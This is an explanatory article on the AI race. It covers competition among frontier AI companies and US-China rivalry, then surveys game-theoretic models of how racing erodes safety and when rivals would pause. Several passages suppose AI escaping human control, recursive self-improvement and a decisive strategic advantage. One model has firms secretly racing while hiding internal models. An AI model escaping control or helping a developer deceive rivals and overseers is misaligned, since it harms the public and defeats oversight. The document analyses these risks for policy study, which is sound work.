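# The AI race: competition between AI companies, national rivalry over superintelligence, and the story of a US-China-only contest

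## Who is racing, and toward what

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The phrase covers two overlapping contests. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete to release the best models. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, compete for the economic and military strength they expect AI to bring. American politicians who speak of "the AI race" usually mean the contest with China, and many believe the United States has to win it.

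The most commonly named goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar at the most competent humans. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, doubts that AGI will be a definite event and expects something more like a gradual realisation. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted dates have since moved much earlier, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade.

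Building such systems takes compute, meaning the advanced chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. According to Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15%, measured by the performance of their chip clusters. The US government has tried to protect this advantage with export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. It restricted chip sales in 2022 but has since loosened the rules repeatedly, for example by letting the chip designer Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

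AI abilities also spread without chip sales, through open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models because their parameters, the numbers learned in training, are public. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on computers their makers control, and customers use them over the internet. Open weights alone don't make a model open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models that also come with their training data and code.

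Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can distil a closed model without access to its parameters by sending it a very large number of questions and training on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, 2026).

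### The developers

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI models of its time. As of December 2026, the leading companies are American: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes GPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. In mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse models, and Amazon makes Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 also counts xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the American giants (*四位掌权者，四种命运*). xAI has merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

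The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM), MiniMax, Tencent (Hy) and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which does particularly well in video generation. Several of them publish the weights of their models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

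Who is ahead depends partly on the measure. On Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week to November 22, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd, as the technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Arena's votes measure what users like, while Artificial Analysis tests what models can do, so their rankings may differ. Neither ranking covers unreleased models.

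### Companies and states

The companies in the race are mostly American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a critic of the two-country story who says that the race to AGI is, in practice, between companies based mainly in the United States that are competing against each other. These companies pay for it largely with private money. Segal compares the more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with the roughly $3.3 billion that the federal government put into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Earlier technologies that American power rests on, such as nuclear physics and spaceflight, grew out of public funding.

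The state race is between governments, which mostly do not build frontier models themselves but influence the companies that do through export controls, regulation, military contracts and energy policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In its 2024 report, a congressional commission on relations with China had already recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

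Company leaders have often linked the two contests. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). But a company's interests can diverge from its government's. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran.

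The distinction also affects what could be done about the race. American companies would keep competing even if China dropped out, because an American "win" would still be a loss for OpenAI if Anthropic were the winner. Congress could slow all the American companies together by passing a law, without a treaty. How much such a law would disadvantage the United States depends on how close China is, what it is aiming for and how much a lead matters.

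### Why a lead seems worth having

The most obvious reason to race is money. In late November, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $70 billion, and each company was worth well over a trillion dollars, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that revenues from frontier models had already grown by more than 400% in a year. A strong model attracts customers, current and expected customers attract investors, and the investors' money buys compute for the next model. Parekh puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, which makes sense only if both companies expect demand to keep growing very fast.

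It is less clear that a commercial lead sustains itself. A social network gains value from each new member, which makes it hard to leave. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few such network effects and that users switch between models according to cost and convenience. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. If such models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the price, the leaders' profit margins will shrink, however good their next models are.

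Countries are also competing for talent. Segal describes the United States as the place that attracts the most talented AI researchers, although China trains close to half of the world's top tier. If a country fell behind, some of the researchers who could help it regain the lead might therefore leave.

Military officials have their own reasons for racing. When US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into a range of military systems, he said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users. Some analysts fear that a much more advanced AI could make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues cite the opposing view of the political scientist James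 Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disrupt by cyberattack.

The most consequential reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If this loop becomes strong enough, it leads to an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid advance from AGI to superintelligence. The early stages are arguably visible already. AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering, and Benaich's (2026) introduction to *The State of AI Report 2026* lists "AI is building AI" first among the year's themes.

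A simple example shows why this loop makes a small lead look so valuable, and why people disagree about it. Suppose two rivals' measured abilities double every six months, and the follower is three months behind. While the doubling lasts, the follower stays three months behind, at about 71% of the leader's level, but the absolute gap between them also doubles every six months. If only the ratio or the time needed to catch up matters, the leader gains no lasting advantage. But if some much higher level of ability would let its holder disarm everyone else, a three-month lead may be enough to do so. And if the leader's loop starts first and runs faster, the lag itself grows.

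Arbel and Tokson doubt that improvement will stay exponential, because of diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. They also expect followers to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Both predictions concern a process that has barely begun. Rendall and colleagues treat the possibility of an intelligence explosion as a danger in its own right, since it could give one state a decisive advantage very quickly.

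### Races, arms races and competition

An ordinary race ends at a finish line, and the first to cross it wins. The space race came close to this, because landing on the Moon was a visible event that only one country could achieve first. An arms race has no finish line. Each state builds up weapons because the other is doing so, and a lead lasts until the other side responds. This often involves a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself look threatening to others and provoke a response. The forum post *counter considerations on ai arms races* points out that an arms race can leave both sides worse off even if one of them gains relative power. Ordinary competition, such as that between carmakers, also has no end, but rivals can profit at the same time, and they compete on price and reliability as well as speed.

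Whether the race has a finish line affects how much a developer loses by delaying. A developer with a three-month lead might want to spend four extra months on safety testing. If the first to finish wins a single permanent prize, the developer loses that prize by waiting. Without a finish line, it loses some sales or a temporary advantage, and can weigh that loss against the harm the testing might prevent. Most governments make this kind of comparison when they regulate medicines or power stations.

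*AI's global race in the dark* (Axios, 2025) described a competition "with no clear prize or finish line". AGI is a poor candidate for a finish line while nobody agrees on what would count as reaching it. Rivals can also copy an advance quickly, which makes a finish line even harder to identify. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. But the release showed rivals that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those lasting leads to factories and tacit manufacturing knowledge, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

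The best candidate for a real finish line is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014. Whether AI could confer such an advantage depends on how powerful the technology becomes and how fast others can follow. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, adds that the kind of conflict between the rivals also matters. The order in which countries got the atomic bomb would have mattered enormously during the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second or third made as much difference in the Cold War.

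### Four claims in one story

The race narrative, the public story that AI development is a contest with a winner, has a familiar Washington form. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, summarises it as the belief in a decisive race with China for AGI in which whoever crosses the line first gains a permanent strategic advantage. People tend to accept or reject this story whole. In its US-China-only version it contains four separate claims, each of which could be true or false:

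- Only the United States and China can reach the frontier. This is a claim about capacity. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the contest fundamentally a two-country one, and Segal's count of notable models for 2024 fits that description, with forty from the United States, fifteen from China and three from Europe.
- Both countries are trying to reach superintelligence. This is a claim about aims, and strong Chinese models do not prove it, since a company can build them for the sake of sales and a government can want them for its factories. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on such a race.
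- Whoever is first wins lastingly. This claim needs a finish line. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology whom Roggeveen quotes, doubts it because Chinese developers are not years behind and could follow closely, much as other countries followed the United States in building the bomb.
- Other countries have no say. This is a claim about influence, which can exist without a frontier model. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, for instance, and both leading countries need such chips.

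Some of these claims could be true and others false. Two countries might be alone at the frontier and still depend on suppliers in other countries. Chinese companies might be a few months behind American ones while their government pursues something other than superintelligence. Both governments might want superintelligence, and the first to get it might still lose its lead within a year.

The argument that the United States must not slow down depends mainly on two claims, that whoever is first wins a lasting victory and that China is trying to be first. If the victory would not last, coming second would mean losing income and some security, which a government could accept for a good enough reason. If China is not trying to be first, the United States may have more time than the story implies, although an American rush could persuade Beijing to start. The capacity and influence of other countries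 matter more to the question of who would have to agree to a slowdown for it to hold.

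## Why competitors cut safety: the basic race model

An AI disaster would also hurt the developer that caused it, so even a selfish company has some reason to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can outweigh that reason. Many later models of an AI race start from the same trade-off between safety and speed.

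In the model, each team chooses how careful to be, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. Experiments can test whether real people behave this way, but the equilibrium at least shows which choices the incentives favor.

### The rules

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI.

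- Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Chance gives each team a number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Every unit of safety therefore costs one unit of speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no effect on this risk.
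- A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The upper limit on capability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.1, almost any team can overtake the others by being slightly less careful, but if they range from 0 to 10, taking more risk rarely changes who wins.

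### How careful teams become careless

Armstrong and colleagues first consider a race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This resembles the situation in 2013, when AI groups knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard powerful AI would be to build or which approach would work.

If two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1 both start out completely safe, each wins half the time, so each expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.97, its chance of winning rises to about 52% and its expected payoff to 0.504. The other team has the same incentive to lower its safety.

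To find where the cutting stops, suppose that every team has safety s and one team lowers its own by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth es to the team, because it expects s if it wins and (1 − e)s if a rival does. The gain is therefore es × d/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by d. This costs it d/n. Gain and cost are equal when es/µ = 1/n, which gives

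s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, cutting never pays and every team stays completely safe.

In the example, safety settles at 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. Each team still wins half the time, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so both would be better off if they could hold each other to full safety. With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. Each team has only one chance in five of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

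### When teams know more

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', which Armstrong and colleagues call private information. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it gains little by cutting safety and loses more if its AI fails. A weak team gains more by cutting safety and has less to lose. If each team balances gain against loss as before, a team with capability c chooses safety c/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. In the two-team example k is 2, so a team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75 and a team with capability 0.5 chooses 0.25.

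With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. Let s be the leader's safety. The runner-up can win only by setting its own safety more than Δ below s, which gives it an expected payoff of less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1. Once Δ/e is below 1, safety falls as the lead shrinks, and it is very low in a close race.

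Averaging over all the capabilities that chance could give the teams produces these risks of disaster:

- No information: 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en, and 0 otherwise.
- Private information: 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- Public information: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. Otherwise the risk is that amount plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

With µ = 1.5, the formulas give:

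| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The table shows that more teams, more enmity and more information usually make the race more dangerous, though some of these patterns are more reliable than others.

### The number of teams

When teams have no information, adding more teams raises the risk for the reason already given. When information is public, adding teams raises the risk because the top two are closer together on average in a larger field. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, which is 0.5 for two teams and 0.25 for five in the example.

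Under private information, adding teams has two opposite effects on risk. A team of any given ability takes more risks when it has more rivals, but the winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable, and capable teams are more careful. With enmity at 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. At that point the risk is only about 5% with either number of teams, so the exception matters little for dangerous races. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge will usually help.

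*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In its model, when more companies share the industry's resources, more of the total goes into speed. Above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why company leaders call for regulation while spending billions on the technology they warn about, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on each company to keep up.

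### Enmity

Raising enmity never makes the basic race safer. Enmity depends on how bad a disaster would be as well as on how much the teams dislike each other. Suppose a team values winning at 10, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −10. A rival's success is then 10 worse than winning and a disaster is 20 worse, so enmity is 10/20, or 0.5. If the team valued a disaster at −90 instead, enmity would be 0.1. For two teams with µ = 1.5 and public information, the risk of disaster would then be about 7% instead of 30%.

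An enmity of 1 is therefore an extreme assumption if the disaster is human extinction. Few people at OpenAI can think losing to Anthropic would be as bad as extinction. Some people in Washington may feel that way about losing to China, particularly if they expect the loss to be permanent. Teams might also misjudge the danger, which the basic model does not allow for.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the catastrophe affects every rival's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy, so even a much worse catastrophe would not deter anyone. The results differ because in the basic model a team's own caution changes the danger, since the winner's safety level decides the outcome. A company that believes its rivals will take the same risk whatever it does will expect its own restraint to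 prevent very little.

Sharing the winnings is one way to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies an agreement under which the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a company, because some of the money goes to something it values. Suppose the companies pledge half the prize and value donated money 60% as much as money they keep. Enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625, and in the two-team example with public information the risk of disaster falls from 52% to 36%. This works only if the companies trust the winner to pay, and a company with transformative AI might be able to obstruct the courts meant to enforce the pledge.

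### Information as a hazard

Surprisingly, knowledge can make everyone less safe. In the basic model, teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams that know something, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble that it wouldn't have if it didn't know its position. Bostrom calls harm from spreading true information an "information hazard."

Whether public or private information is safer depends on how much ability matters (µ). With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67, and private information is safer after that. At µ = 3, the risk is 16% with public information and 8% with private. When ability matters a lot, a reckless winner is rare under private information because it requires every team to be weak. Under public information, it requires only that the top two teams be close in ability,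 however strong they are.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the team with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. The paper uses "decisiveness" to mean how strongly the score affects the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 points gives a team a 52% chance of beating its rival. At 6, the chance is 65%, and as decisiveness grows without limit, the game becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied. Low decisiveness makes cutting corners less worthwhile, so races are usually safer when luck plays a large part. Whether secrecy makes the race safer also depends on decisiveness. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6.

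Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more missiles. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a false belief about being behind can speed up a race, but it is weaker evidence that such a belief makes a country skip safety checks, since the main effect was more missiles.

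AI companies today are somewhere between the private and public cases, since public rankings leave out their unreleased models. A rule that made companies disclose those models could calm a race if it revealed a wide gap between them, or intensify it if the gap was narrow.

### If there is more than one prize

In the basic model, one winner takes everything. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that arriving early makes a company more likely to win a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company that loses still keeps some value of its own, unless a catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of them all.

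Gan compares three racing companies with three that follow a common rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff. The racers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The racing figures are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison shows only how much difference competition would make if that scenario were roughly right.

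The gap arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds to the industry but keeps the whole benefit of being early. If the prize did not depend on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%, even though the companies would still ignore most of the danger they impose on each other. When companies do race, the chance is 53% with two companies and 81% with four. These figures are based on the assumption that adding companies doesn't change how dangerous the industry is at a given pace. If each new company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies can race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises with each added company in Gan's calculations for one to five companies.

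Gan also finds that complete openness would remove the race. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with the result about information hazards, because knowing how far a rival has got may tempt a company to overtake it, but a company that has all of the rival's discoveries has no lead to overcome. In practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, which Gan's model leaves out.

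### If safety does not cost speed

The basic model treats safety purely as a disadvantage in the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets this disadvantage, which researchers call a safety tax, vary in size and even become an advantage. Its example of a low tax is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it were both capable and safe. Developers stay careful when the tax is low, even if they are evenly matched, but when it is high, helping a weaker developer catch up can start a race to the bottom on safety.

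Customers can also pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Those businesses bear some of the costs when the AI is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among these businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. This result applies best to failures that a customer would notice and pay for, such as a chatbot that gives harmful advice. A business has much less reason to pay extra to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

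Competition can even slow deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can make companies deploy too early, but that companies may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much being first is worth.

Cheaper or more plentiful safety work sometimes reduces the danger less than expected, because developers can use the extra margin to go faster. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety spending from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The companies respond by moving compute from customers to research, raising research's share of compute from 50% to 75%.

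### If the losers can cause a disaster too

In the basic model, a reckless team that loses the race does no harm. This assumption makes sense if a disaster can come only from the first AI of its kind. But several companies now run powerful models at the same time, and an accident could happen at any of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk of disaster too, and find that both sides become less careful. Part of the benefit of a team's precautions then comes only if its rival wins, and a team with high enmity places little value on that part. In the two-team example with no information and an enmity of 1, giving the winner's and loser's safety equal weight raises the risk from 25% to 63%. The main version of Jensen and colleagues' model goes further by letting every developer cause a disaster independently, whoever wins. The basic model may therefore understate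 the danger of a race with many strong competitors.

### If teams can wait

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and change course, as the two companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) do when they adjust their speed over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) partly captures this with two states that can deploy a technology now, wait until they understand it better, or deploy a weaker version that they already understand well.

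This option to wait means a safer technology can produce a more dangerous race. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Each state always uses its most advanced version of the technology if the risk of disaster is less than about 17% per use. Just above 17%, the trailing state decides to wait, and the overall risk drops. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore bring the trailing state back into the race and make a disaster more likely. Larger improvements do reduce the overall risk, and when enmity is high even small ones are more likely to help, because the states would have taken the gamble anyway.

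Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the basic model about close races. Under public information, Armstrong's teams are most reckless when they are level. In the newer model, a state that is behind but close enough to have a chance can be more dangerous than an equal. It may gamble on a technology it barely understands if enmity is high and the technology has a fair chance of working. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the risk falls. A state that is far behind gives up.

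## When rivals would hold back

Unlike the teams in the basic race model, real companies can slow down and see whether their rivals follow. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination should be so hard if both companies want it.

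### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would gain by breaking the pause, so a promise to stop means little unless someone can enforce it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each does best by doing what the other does. A joint pause between AI rivals would then be stable because neither side gains by breaking it, but a joint race would also be stable because neither gains by stopping alone. This is a coordination problem, and the main obstacle to a pause is doubt about what the other side will do.

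If the technology is dangerous enough, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) shows this with a simple model. Two equal rivals each decide whether to build superintelligence, and if neither does, both get 0. Suppose that winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1 and a disaster is worth −20. If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, a side that builds alone can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so it has no reason to break a pause. If both build, each can expect −2, while a side that holds back as the other builds can expect −2.9. This is a stag hunt because each side does best by doing what the other does. If the chance of disaster were only 2%, building alone would be worth 0.58 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when the probability of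 disaster reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster, which is about 4.8% in this example.

The post replies to people who think nobody can stop the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting. Hunter Ash argued on social media that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%, since a rival that secretly builds a safe AI wins everything. The post is right that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, but the trust required for a pause does. In the example with a 10% risk, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 45% likely to pause. If losing were worth −5 instead of −1, that figure would rise to 71%.

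Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument about states and call the situation a trust dilemma. They accept the usual assumption behind racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a race would raise the risks of great-power war, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy, so states that care about survival should prefer to cooperate.

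### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026 by the two economists who wrote *Racing to Ruin*, studies rivals that can adjust to each other at every moment.

- Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of all its past progress.
- A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A firm that races will eventually outrun it, while a firm on the threshold that moves at speed g stays level with it. This is pacing.
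- There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters occur, stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety.
- A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.
- A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms discount future profits at rate r.

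If both firms start level on the threshold and pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without any danger. For each unit of current profit, this future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the danger may keep growing too. The effective hazard, h, reduces this changing danger to one number. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing hazard. Racing is then worth

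1/(r − (α − β) + h).

The model has three regions, depending on the size of h:

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β),** permanent racing is stable and permanent joint pacing is not.
- **From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α,** racing and pacing are both stable.
- **Above (1 − g)α,** pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing. Racing together raises their profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β), which is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is smaller than that gain. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. If that firm slows from 1 to g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress hurts it as much as before, so the hazard must be greater for slowing alone to make sense. The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, so the range in which both outcomes are stable exists because each firm's progress hurts the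 other.

### A worked example

The paper gives an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The hazard falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0, so racing and pacing are both stable. Joint pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and joint racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms would be about 16% better off if they both paced.

Now suppose one firm is level with the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. What the slowdown is worth depends on what happens next:

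| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Paces | Catches up, then paces too | 0.370 |
| Races at once | Races | 0.345 |
| Paces until caught, then races | Always races | 0.340 |

The firms face a coordination problem, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Against a rival that is willing to pace, the leader gets 0.370 by pacing and 0.345 by racing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better by racing even then. Against a rival that always races, pacing gives up the lead for a short period of safety, and the leader gets 0.340.

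In this example, a leader that slows down loses only about 0.005 if its rival races on and gains about 0.025 if the rival slows down too, so slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of a matching response is above about 17%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. A firm that expected to lose its customers for good when it lost its lead would need to be much more confident that its rival would follow.

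### What makes pacing easier or harder

Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour pacing in this model. If safety advances at g = 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But permanent racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance from the threshold.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite result, that greater danger deters nobody. In that model, almost the entire prize goes to the company that deploys first, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* companies earn profits continuously and a leader can limit the danger by slowing down.

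Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If their existing models are already beyond the safety threshold, those models remain dangerous during a pause. Two equal firms that are slightly beyond the threshold will pause until safety catches up. If they are too far beyond it, they race, because waiting would make them give up too much growth and still leave them exposed to danger. Firms that would have paced earlier may therefore be unwilling to do so later.

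Cooperation in this model is also demanding for the leader, which has to let its rival catch up. The follower keeps racing until the two are level. If it slowed down sooner, the leader would have to wait longer and would find waiting less attractive.

The threat of a permanent race can also keep firms pacing. Both firms pace as long as both always have, and both race forever if either stops pacing. The paper shows that, for a wide range of profit functions, this works whenever each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing, provided the hazard never becomes so high that the threat is no longer believable.

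One company's example may achieve less when there are more companies. In Gan's model of three companies, described in the previous section, if a single company adopts the safer common pace, its rivals respond by slowing only part of the way to that pace. Risk then falls by less than it would under a rule for all three.

### Hidden internal models

In the main model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's capabilities immediately. But real AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. In another version, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag, when the rival deploys its new AI model.

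During the lag, a firm can cheat by racing while its rival still believes that both are pacing. By the time the rival notices, the cheat has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are moving at full speed. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting because it produces a larger lead. When h is between the two cutoffs and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, joint pacing is stable only if the lag is no longer than L*.

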